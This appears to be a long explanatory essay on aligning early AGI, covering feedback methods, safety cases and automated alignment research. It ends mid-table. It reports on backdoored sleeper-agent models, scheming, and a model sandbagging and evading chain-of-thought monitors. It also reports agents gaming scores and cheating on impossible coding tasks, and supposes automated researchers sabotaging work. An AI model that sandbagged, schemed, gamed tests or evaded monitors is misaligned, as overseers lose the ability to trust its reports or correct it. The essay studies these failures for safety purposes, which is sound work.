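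Feedback fails when the judge can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Suppose raters give 0.3 points for an honest "I don't know", 1 point for an answer that looks right, and nothing for an answer they recognise as wrong. If they recognise 60 percent of wrong answers, a wrong answer gets 0.4 points on average, so training favours it over admitting ignorance. Raters would have to recognise more than 70 percent of wrong answers for training to favour honesty. Recognising them gets harder as models come to know more than their raters. Shah and colleagues compare it to judging a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go.

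Some researchers hope to use AI to help people judge a model's answers. In a method known as debate, two copies of a model look for flaws in each other's answers and explain them to a human judge, who might then understand a subtle mistake they would otherwise have missed. Dung and Mai (2025) review debate and several other training methods in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They know of no case in which anyone has built debate into a highly capable general system. They also doubt that people could follow a debate between minds far more capable than their own, since gorillas couldn't judge a debate between people. The two copies might also cooperate against the judge.

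A strong model might also learn the intended behaviour from a weaker supervisor. In experiments by Burns and colleagues (2023), which Dung and Mai summarise, strong models trained on the imperfect judgements of weaker supervisors outperformed those supervisors on some tasks but not all. This method fits existing training well. But it needs each generation of AI to be good enough to teach the next, so it could fail if ability jumps suddenly.

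Even a model that has had all the standard training can go wrong afterwards. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code. The models then behaved badly in many areas that had nothing to do with code, an effect called emergent misalignment. A developer who adapts a safe model to a new job therefore has to test its general behaviour again.

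### Training on written rules

Deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI, teaches a model why some answers score better than others, which a model trained only on scores has to infer. Developers write down the rules and collect examples in which a model reasons about which rules apply before it answers. They train the model on the good examples without showing it the rules, so that it learns to recall them. Then they reward it for answers that follow the rules.

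In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, tried this method against scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues aims that its developers don't intend. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Cases*, a secondary summary, reports scheming in 8.7 to 19 percent of test scenarios before the training and 0.3 to 0.4 percent after it. Whichever of the before and after figures are paired, the rate fell more than twentyfold. If the reduction held outside the tests, it would be among the most valuable results for a developer with little time, because the method needs no new kind of model.

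A scheming rate of 0.4 percent is still too high for an AGI that could do irreversible harm. Over 1,000 independent opportunities, it would have a 98 percent chance of scheming at least once.

The rate outside the tests could also be higher. If a model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those, a rate of 0.4 percent in tests corresponds to 4 percent everywhere else. Test recognition would exaggerate the improvement only if the training had made the model better at recognising tests, or more inclined to behave well when it did. Rules against scheming might have either effect, because the model could also learn from them what its testers are looking for. To find out, a developer would have to measure how often the model recognises tests before and after the training, and repeat the comparison on tests that it doesn't recognise.

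Written rules also help only in situations their writers anticipated. A model that has learned never to deceive its users may still take a harmful action that no rule mentions. An AI can also recite a rule without having the goal of following it, as the smile-maximising AI could have done with every rule its programmers wrote.

### Looking for hidden aims

Training a model doesn't show whether the training worked, so developers need a separate check. In an alignment stress test, one team names an assumption that the safety plan depends on, and another team tries to prove it false. The second team may build a "model organism", which is a model with a known fault, to see whether the usual methods find or remove the fault.

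The best-known fault of this kind is a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when its instructions contain a certain trigger. Hubinger and colleagues planted one in 2024, and Dung and Mai report that human feedback, training on examples of good conduct, and training on hostile inputs could together fail to remove it. Ordinary testing is also unlikely to find a backdoor. If a trigger appears in one request in a million, 100,000 randomly chosen tests have only about a 10 percent chance of including it.

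Stress tests of Astra show how difficult inspection has become. When OpenAI told the model to underperform deliberately on evaluations (sandbagging), it could do so without being caught. When told to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. These tests measured what Astra could do when instructed, and they are not evidence that it would do the same without instructions. But inspectors can no longer trust a clean result on the grounds that Astra is incapable of faking one.

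Testers can miss faults that aren't hidden if they don't create the conditions in which those faults appear. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. During limited use inside the company, it failed in new ways that earlier tests had not captured. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the training and then restored limited access. This approach suits gradual progress, because each failure improves the next round of tests, but it is much less suitable for an AGI whose first serious failure might be catastrophic.

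### Reading a network's internal representations

Developers can also examine the numbers inside a network while it works. One method, representation engineering, looks for a pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty. It works roughly like this:

1. Researchers give the model many prompts that make it answer honestly, and many that make it lie.
2. They record the network's activity in each case.
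3. They subtract the average activity for lies from the average for honest answers. The difference is a direction that stands for honesty.
4. They measure how far the activity behind a new answer points in that direction, or add some of the direction to the activity to make the model more honest.

Suppose two numbers describe the activity, although a real network has thousands. If the average is (3, 1) for honest answers and (1, 2) for lies, the direction is the difference, (2, −1). To score an answer, we multiply each number in its activity by the matching number in the direction and add the results. The average honest answer scores 5 and the average lie scores 0. An answer with activity (2, 3) scores 4 − 3 = 1, so it looks more like a lie. Adding half of the direction changes the activity to (3, 2.5) and raises the score to 3.5.

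A related method uses a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the activity down into many separate concepts. It can be more precise, but it is hard to apply to large models and its results are hard to check.

The most encouraging result concerns emergent misalignment. Dung and Mai cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that traced this broad misbehaviour to internal patterns associated with "evil" characters the models had learned about in their initial training. A developer could watch for these patterns after adapting a model to a new task and perhaps suppress them. This would address a cause of the misbehaviour that testing the model's answers might miss.

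Detecting lies from a direction in a model's activations doesn't amount to reading the model's goals. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues wrote that interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, had not yet enabled anyone to check whether a model was only pretending to be aligned or whether its explanation of an answer matched its actual reasons. A direction found using simple lies may not detect a complicated deception, and a model that had learned to deceive early in training might produce misleading patterns.

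When lies are rare, most of a detector's flags can also be false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of lies and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest answers, and one answer in 1,000 is a lie. Out of 100,000 answers, it will flag 90 lies and 999 honest answers, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. The detector is still useful if a more accurate method can examine the 1,089 flagged answers, which is much less work than examining all 100,000.

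### Reading a model's written reasoning

Today's most capable models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is mostly in ordinary language, which makes it unusually easy for developers to check for bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls this a unique opportunity for safety, but warns that it may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, endorsed the paper.

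In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another model reads a model's chain of thought and looks for signs of cheating, deception or sabotage. Monitoring is most reliable when a task is so difficult that the model can't do it without writing down intermediate steps. When the task is easy, the model can leave out the incriminating part.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that monitoring the chain of thought had become harder with Astra, whose chain of thought was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the company's description of two kinds of test, one in which the testers did nothing to influence what the monitor would see and one in which they gave the model an incentive to evade it. Monitorability fell even in the first kind. According to The Stack, it was lower at most output lengths, so Astra's brevity can't fully explain the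 drop.

The second kind of test gave more worrying results. Forkast reports that Astra's measured ability to control its chain of thought was 60.9 percent, up from 16.1 percent for Sol at the same length. When testers told Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less than 11 percent of its misbehaviour. At that rate, a model that attempted sabotage 20 times would probably be caught at least once if the attempts were independent, but it might have done the damage by then. Gizmodo quotes one evaluation in which telling the model about a monitor could make it write a disproportionately short chain of thought.

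There are two reasons for caution about this evidence. OpenAI found no sign that Astra concealed messages in innocent-looking text, so evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The worst results also came from tests in which people asked the model to evade detection. But Tomek Korbak, who works on the problem at OpenAI, wrote that reading the chain of thought "has no good substitute now". If he is right, a developer whose next model was an AGI would be losing one of its best ways to inspect a model when it most needed one.

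The cause is disputed. Fortune (2026) describes reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, a design in which the network runs the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next piece of text. This allows more reasoning without a written trace. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited its use of the design to keep the reasoning legible. He expected that monitoring could become harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to the design. The cause matters because developers could abandon a design and lose some performance, but would find it much harder to stop a more capable model from needing fewer written steps.

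Developers can at least avoid making the problem worse. If they penalise a model whenever its chain of thought mentions cheating, it may keep cheating but stop mentioning it. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest keeping monitors out of the training signal.

### Why several measures can fail together

None of these measures is good enough alone, so developers use several and hope that one will catch what another misses. If three measures each miss 20 percent of failures and do so independently, 0.8 percent of failures (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get past all three. Dung and Mai give a more extreme example, in which ten independent measures that each fail 10 percent of the time all fail once in ten billion times.

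Real measures probably share some weaknesses. Suppose one common cause, such as a model that has learned to deceive its testers, defeats all three measures in 10 percent of cases, and they are independent in the rest. They then miss

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.008 = 10.7 percent

which is 13 times as many as without the common cause. The best way to improve on this isn't obvious until one does the arithmetic.

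| Change to the three measures | Share of failures missed |
|---|---|
| No change | 10.7% |
| Add a fourth with the same weakness | 10.1% |
| Halve the ordinary miss rate of all three | 10.1% |
| Halve the common cause, to 5% of cases | 5.8% |
| Add a fourth that the common cause doesn't affect but that misses half of all failures | 5.4% |
| Add a fourth that the common cause doesn't affect and that misses 20% | 2.1% |

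A mediocre measure with a different weakness is therefore more useful than a large improvement to all the existing ones. Dung and Mai likewise recommend that research funders often give priority to methods that fail in unusual circumstances, even if those methods fail more frequently.

To find out which methods these are, they checked seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Besides the methods already described, the techniques include iterated amplification, in which people break a difficult task into parts that weaker AIs can do and then train a stronger AI on the combined result. Another is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions without pursuing goals of its own.

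| Condition | Techniques it might defeat |
|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI, perhaps debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak teachers, debate, perhaps Scientist AI |
| The model learns to deceive early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak teachers, representation engineering, iterated amplification |
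| AI systems cooperate against people | AI feedback, weak teachers, debate, iterated amplification, perhaps Scientist AI |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak teachers, debate |
| Judging an answer is no easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak teachers, debate |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

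The three techniques that are easiest to add to present models (human feedback, AI feedback and weak teachers) share nearly all their weaknesses. This is a problem if general AI arrives early, because a developer with little time would probably rely on these three. The techniques with the fewest shared weaknesses, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, would make a system much more expensive or less capable. Dung and Mai think publicly funded projects might be better placed to develop them than companies in a race.

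Dung and Mai's most practical suggestion is to combine debate with representation engineering, because each covers most of the other's weaknesses. Both could still fail if good behaviour in training didn't carry over to new situations, and nobody knows whether debate works in practice. Dung and Mai may also be too optimistic in treating debate as immune to early deception. They rely on mathematical results in which honest arguments win, but two deceptive copies of a model could agree not to expose each other, a danger they list separately as cooperation between AI systems.

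The table's entries are judgements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. Nobody has measured how often these techniques fail together. Researchers could begin by planting many kinds of fault in test models, applying every technique to each model, and counting the faults that all the techniques miss. This would be more informative than testing each technique alone.

Measures can also weaken each other. Suppose that one model in five has a hidden aim and an inspection catches 80 percent of those. If the developer discards every model that fails and trains a new one from scratch, about 5 percent of the models that pass will have a hidden aim. Suppose instead that the developer saves money by training each failed model until it passes, and that this removes the aim half the time and teaches the model to hide it the other half. Then 12 percent of the models that pass will have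 a hidden aim, and the inspection will no longer detect it. An inspection is therefore more useful if developers keep it separate from training, even though using it in training produces better scores.

### The safety case

A developer still has to decide whether all these measures together are good enough. Companies in aviation and nuclear power use safety cases to make such decisions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular context. It starts with a claim, such as that a model won't cause severe harm when employees use it for programming. The developer divides this into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and explains why together they establish the main claim. Critics can then challenge any step, which they can't do with a list of test results,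 because it leaves readers to work out what the results prove.

Shah and colleagues distinguish four arguments that a safety case for an AI might use:

- Inability: the model couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried.
- Supervision: if the model tried to cause harm, people would notice and stop it.
- Incentives: the training rewarded the intended goal, so the model should have learned that goal.
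- Understanding: researchers know the model's workings well enough to be sure that it is safe.

In 2025, they thought the first argument suited the models of that time but warned that it might soon stop applying. It no longer applies to attacks on computers. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

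To support the second argument, a developer can have a team instruct or train the model to attempt something harmful and see how often it succeeds. Astra's ability to evade monitors in such tests weakens the argument. The argument also has to hold if the AI systems that watch the model are themselves misaligned and deliberately fail to report it. The third argument depends on the model behaving in new situations as it did in training, a weakness shared by six of Dung and Mai's seven techniques. Shah and colleagues considered the fourth argument far out of reach.

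If a safety case needs five independent premises and each has a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 77 percent. If any premise is false, the developer doesn't have the justification it thought it had, though this needn't cause a disaster. Separate arguments for the same claim can help, as long as they don't all rely on the same assumption, such as that the model can't recognise a test.

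OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before a developer continues any reinforcement learning (training that rewards success) on one of its most advanced models. Requiring them before training is a significant change, because dangerous behaviour can now appear before a model is ready for release.

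According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines ask developers to

- check training tasks, by hand and with AI, so that they don't reward cheating
- penalise models that exploit the testing environment
- track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which work must stop
- prevent automated graders from seeing the chain of thought
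- keep records that nobody can alter afterwards

According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the guidelines also call for several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, to review the case, each with the power to veto the training run. Performance reviews of the managers responsible for the run should consider the quality of the case. If nobody responds to a serious alert in time, the run should pause automatically. Developers should also be able to trace how they have used a misaligned model, for example to produce training data or grade other models, so that they can undo the effects. This addresses a shared cause of failure, since one misaligned model could otherwise corrupt several later ones.

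Vetoes give a safety case force, but the people who hold them work for a company that benefits from continuing. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff. He welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries that listing dangers one by one offers no protection against a danger nobody has listed. He would also count any attempt or intention to misbehave as an incident, even if something prevented it. This is good advice for a small field with little evidence, because a failed attempt reveals as much about a model's aims as a successful one.

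OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal, and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. Its guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model. By November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes OpenAI had introduced. It also stated that OpenAI could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so the company doesn't claim that training alone makes its models safe.

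### What a system card can establish

Developers publish most of their evidence in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and how it was tested. A system card can establish that a model did better than its predecessor on particular tests, that it has reached a dangerous level of ability, or that a particular safeguard failed. The Astra card is valuable partly because it includes unfavorable findings about the chain of thought.

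Testing can't establish that a model has no hidden aim, or that it will behave well in situations unlike the tests. Even if a model completed 54,000 independent tasks without a serious violation, a developer could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate was below about one in 18,000. At that rate, a model that performed ten million similar tasks a day would commit more than 500 serious violations daily. That upper limit would hold only for similar tasks, and only if the testers noticed every violation and the model didn't know it was being tested.

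*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, finds that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, especially now that risks appear during development. The institute is working with companies on shared practices but doesn't intend to impose them.

OpenAI has since proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, which developers could raise as safeguards improve (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. To compare models, OpenAI suggests combining other evaluations with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts what comes next in a text. Perplexity is easy to measure but doesn't show whether a model can evade a monitor.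 The other evaluations would have to include tests in which the model tries to do so, because Astra behaved better than Sol on most measures but was much harder to inspect.

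## Leaving the rest of the problem to AI researchers

If a full solution to alignment were on its way, safeguards for today's models would have to last only a few years. Under a plan called handover, AI would find that solution. Developers would align a system just well enough to do alignment research, satisfy themselves that they could trust it, and leave it to work out how to align its more capable successors.

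### From better tools to automated researchers

The idea goes back at least to 2013, when Karnofsky suggested that many of the hardest problems could wait for better AI tools. According to MIRI's summary, he wasn't sure these problems would turn out to matter, so if people waited, they might not have to solve some of them. He also thought the tools might include an AGI. Yudkowsky's two objections, that there might be too little time and that the tools might be unsafe, are still among the main ones.

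Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, turned the idea into a research plan in 2022. He proposed building a "minimal viable product" for alignment, borrowing the business term for the simplest usable version of a product. This would be an AI aligned well enough to speed up the work of aligning more capable AI. Leike thought that people might be unable to find a permanent solution without help. The next year, OpenAI announced that he and Ilya Sutskever would lead a team to carry out the plan, and promised the team a fifth of the company's computing power. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes the aim as a trustworthy AI researcher of about human ability that would help solve the rest of the problem, all within four years.

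The argument for handover has three steps:

1. A system of about human ability is easier to align than a much stronger one.
2. Checking research is easier than doing it, so people can tell whether the system's work is good.
3. Developers can run many copies of the system, which will work fast and in parallel.

### An easier system to align

Leike thought an automated researcher could do its job without being fully aligned. It wouldn't need to act in the world or use the open internet, and it wouldn't have to reveal everything it knew, as long as it was sometimes helpful.

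The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more general argument in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He considers an AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. If people could build an aligned superintelligence by themselves, they could also build this AI, because it is no harder to build. They might also manage to build it even if they couldn't build an aligned superintelligence by themselves.

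This is a good argument about difficulty, but it doesn't show that the AI researcher would be safe to use. An AI that good at alignment research would be good at AI research in general, and might be able to escape or sabotage its developers' work. Carlsmith expects any AI that could seize control to be capable of top-level alignment research too, partly because it would eventually have to align its own successors. He infers that AIs capable of this research will probably exist for at least some time before people lose control, which is less comforting if that time is short.

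The system might also be scheming against its developers. Scheming might never arise in the systems the developers want to use, or they might detect and prevent it. If neither happens, they could still try to get good research out of a schemer, but Carlsmith finds this quite scary. People would need to spot deliberate sabotage, and even then the AI could hold back its best work.

Developers can at least hand over the work gradually. Carlsmith distinguishes having AI do the research from handing it off completely, after which people no longer do anything to keep the research safe or sound. Short of a complete hand-off, AI systems could keep running experiments while people examine the results and step in only when they find a problem.

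### Research that people can check

Leike told 80,000 Hours that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. He also argued that if people couldn't recognise a good proposal from an AI, even with AI help, they couldn't recognise one from a colleague either.

Carlsmith points out that people usually have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do the job well. They have much less evidence of this kind about an AI, so they have to evaluate the researcher as well as the research. An employer's checks may catch every innocent mistake in an employee's code and still miss a bug that the employee has hidden. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

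How hard the checking is depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith describes three:

- Improving a number, such as how often a model lies in a standard test. Anybody can see whether the number has improved.
- Ordinary science, in which researchers interpret experiments and test the interpretation with new ones. People have a good record of judging this, and of judging mathematics.
- Conceptual research, which people have to judge by thinking and arguing because they can't test it before they rely on it. Examples are new accounts of how AI might go wrong, overall strategies and parts of a safety case. People have a poor record here, as the long disagreements in philosophy show.

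Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds, and he would use the automated researchers to find better ways of checking the third. For example, they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether people who had missed the mistakes could find them with AI help. He suspects that building the first automated researcher won't require a major conceptual advance, but he expects a safe superintelligence to require conceptual work.

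Having many ideas to choose from makes imperfect checking more dangerous. Leike asked what the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future model would look like, or the best of a million. Suppose that 1 percent of the ideas are good, and that 0.1 percent are wrong in a way that makes them look even better to reviewers than the good ones. If the reviewers always choose the idea that looks best, their chance of choosing a good one is

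| Ideas to choose from | Chance of choosing a good one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | below 0.01% |

With a million ideas, the reviewers are practically certain to choose a bad one. More ideas therefore help only up to a point, which depends on how often the reviewers are fooled.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that errors like these could lead people to release a dangerous system even if no AI is scheming. When people train an AI on their own approval, the mistakes that remain are the ones people don't notice. An AI may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. For instance, it might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. The paper cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 percent of coding tasks that were impossible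 to complete honestly. Reviewers can still catch most such behaviour fairly easily, but may not be able to when the work is harder to verify.

People can also make mistakes when they combine sound results. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is scheming. Ten papers then report reassuring results, each of which was three times as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about one in 236,000. But suppose they all depend on the same assumption, which still has a 10 percent chance of being false, and that if it is false, the papers are no evidence either way. Then the chance of scheming is about 2 percent, nearly 5,000 times as high. Papers by copies of one AI are especially likely to share assumptions.

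Science normally recovers from mistakes of this kind. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't count on such a correction, because people might discover an error in a safety assessment only after they had released a misaligned AI. This objection is strongest against letting AI make the final judgement that a system is safe, and much weaker against letting it do experiments that people can repeat.

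### Experiments with a score to improve

Two experiments from 2026 show what AI can do when it has a number to improve. Both come mainly from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in its models doing well. In April, it reported attempts to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it reached its full ability. Two researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Claude agents then worked for five more days, or 800 hours between them, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues including Leike, concludes that automating research of this kind is already practical. But both models in the test were small, and The Decoder reports that the gains vanished in production.

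Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran a broader test. They chose ten failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), and had AI agents reduce each of them in a small open model. The procedure was

1. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 surveyed the published research on the failure.
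2. Five more agents worked in parallel. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also Claude, read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single processor.
5. A separate program scored the result. The agents shared their scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

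The score for each test was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved, so raising a model from 40 to 70 percent scored 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests by taking the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving on some tests and neglecting another. They also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

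For all ten failures, the agents' leading method improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is better evidence than the April result, because a method that merely exploited the original tests would probably not have improved the model on the hidden one.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people who had published on these failures to propose methods. Each had up to eight hours, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test or revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it is partly due to luck. The comparison shows that AI can search through methods much faster than people, but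 not that its ideas are better. But agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, so human guidance about methods may add little to this kind of work.

People still chose the failures and the tests. When the agents had only one test to improve, their methods didn't carry over to other tests. The monitors found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance, and may have missed other cases.

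In the part of the study closest to handover, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet was working to raise the score on that audit, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

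### Experiments with an open question

Handover also requires AI to do research that comes with no score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with "shadow evaluations". The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would any other submission.

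The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and started in much the same directions as the original authors, but then tested their hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and presented the weak negative results as important findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent.

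The main difficulty here was acting on criticism, not checking the work. Before the authors saw the papers, AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults and had never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. So even if checking research is easier than doing it, a good critic is of limited use to a researcher who can't act on the criticism.

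Two papers are a very small sample. The authors knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the marks were too low for a slight prejudice to explain, and the same problems appeared when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They plan to test newer models, which could do better.

The main agents in both studies ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference in results probably comes more from the task than the model. Chen and colleagues' agents had a fixed target and could learn from a new score after each short training run. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question and when to abandon an approach. Alignment needs both kinds of research. A developer in late 2026 could reasonably let AI work on a known failure with good tests, but nobody has shown that AI can discover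 an unknown kind of failure or judge whether a safety case has a gap.

### Why speed might not be enough

In Chen and colleagues' study, an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers earned $150. A company could therefore afford thousands of agents. But Leike acknowledged that an AI able to speed up alignment research might speed up the rest of AI development even more.

Suppose that at the present pace alignment needs ten more years of research and dangerous AI is fifteen years away. Alignment would be ready with five years to spare. But if automation makes alignment research five times as fast and AI development ten times as fast, alignment takes two years and dangerous AI arrives in eighteen months, six months before alignment is ready. Chen and colleagues worry about such a gap between the speedups, because some failures may appear only when an AI works for days at a time,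 and experiments on those failures would take far longer than half an hour.

Some work doesn't go much faster however many researchers there are. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, uses "endgame safety" for the work that people leave until they are already experimenting with powerful AGI. He accepts that some of it is unavoidable, since nobody can test an AGI's code before the code exists. But he rejects the idea that people should save their effort for that stage because they will know more by then. His reasons are that

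- new concepts can take years to develop, and more years to win over people who find them counterintuitive
- a field can't hire large numbers of people at once without accepting some who know little and need training
- findings about safety can influence which kind of AGI developers build, but only before one approach is so far ahead that no other can catch up
- researchers may discover a flaw that they can fix only by starting again, when there is no time to do so.

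Under pressure, he adds, people might settle for a patch that merely teaches a deceptive system not to get caught.

Byrnes's argument about calendar time also applies to automated researchers. If a fifth of a ten-year project can't go any faster, the project will take at least two years even if AI does everything else instantly. The argument about hiring is weaker, because developers can copy a trained AI but not a trained person. But they would still need people who could judge the copies' work, and those people take years to train.

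One commenter replied that it might be better to reach the last stage sooner. If three companies have the best models and one of them cares mainly about safety, perhaps a third of automated research will go to safety. A few years later, with more competitors, that share might be an eighth. The commenter acknowledged that this works only if early AI systems can do useful alignment research, do a large share of it, and are safe enough to use. The NeurIPS experiments are evidence against the first assumption. Hurrying also has a definite drawback, which Byrnes compares to having every alignment researcher hibernate for the years saved.

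### Questions that can wait

Some questions are better left to later AI. *Which questions can't we punt?* (2026) proposes a test for whether research on AI strategy can be punted, or postponed. The paper predicts that AI will eventually give people 100 times their present capacity for such research, perhaps in about five years, but plausibly anywhere from 18 months to 15 years. A year of today's work would then take less than four days. Work done now is therefore worth far less unless it helps people before that point or brings the extra capacity sooner.

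By this test, people should postpone most detailed work on aligning superintelligence, on laws for living alongside it and on dividing up outer space. They should work now on the risks from weaker misaligned AI, on building systems they can trust with later problems, and on preventing early AI from overwhelming researchers with convincing but worthless results. They should also work on basic concepts now, because AI may learn to do research with existing concepts before it can invent good new ones. Even when a question can wait, they should give it a quick first answer, in case postponing it is a mistake.

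This advice is sensible if progress is gradual, as the proposal generally assumes. If AI became dangerous at about the time it became useful for research, all the postponed questions would need answers at once. For alignment, postponing the details of a superintelligence's design is therefore safer than postponing finding out whether the first automated researchers are trustworthy.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that even a fully aligned superintelligence would come too late for some problems. For instance, people might have to face new weapons before it existed. They may also find it easier to agree on sharing power before anyone knows who will have the most. Institutions don't speed up just because research does. If the twentieth century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. People may have to decide just as quickly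 whether to trust an automated researcher, and they will need procedures that already work.

### What people have to do first

People can't rely on an AI to establish its own trustworthiness. They have to align the first automated researcher themselves and check it for hidden aims with whatever inspection methods they have by then. Other AI systems can help only if people already have independent grounds for trusting them.

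They also have to find out how well they can check its research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes and code from a finished project that wasn't in their training data, and comparing the agents' continuation with what the human researchers did. They would also have one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. Both experiments are possible with present models and would show which errors reviewers miss before anything important depends on their reviews. Shadow evaluations can serve the same purpose, since there are always new unpublished papers.

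Each known failure also needs several good tests, including one that the agents never see. Writing these tests is probably the quickest way for people to benefit from automated research, because one set can guide hundreds of attempts. Slow conceptual work and training future reviewers have to start early too, since neither will fit into the last few months.

Developers must then reserve enough time and computing power for the automated researchers to finish. Carlsmith thinks running short of either is an extremely serious danger, and admits he has no clever answer. Even a perfectly trustworthy automated researcher would achieve little if its developer used nearly every copy to build the next model, so he thinks restraint in making AI more capable remains essential.

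Finally, people should agree beforehand on what would count as failure. If the automated researchers find no solution and everybody knows it, developers can still hold back the next model. They lose that chance if they accept a persuasive but wrong answer, and they will be most tempted to accept one when a competitor is about to release its own model.

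## Drawing up a plan for early arrival

A safety measure that is practical for a company a year ahead of its rivals can be impractical for one that will accept only a few weeks' delay. A plan for early arrival therefore has to start from how much time there will be and how much the developer will give up to use that time for safety.

Three well-known plans take different approaches. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), Karnofsky imagined a leading company, Magma, that could build transformative AI by training it on human feedback. In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, listed what a leading developer would have to get right. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research asked what he would tell a company that was sure it would build AGI by 2027.

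| Plan | Expected arrival | Time available | What safety may cost |
|---|---|---|---|
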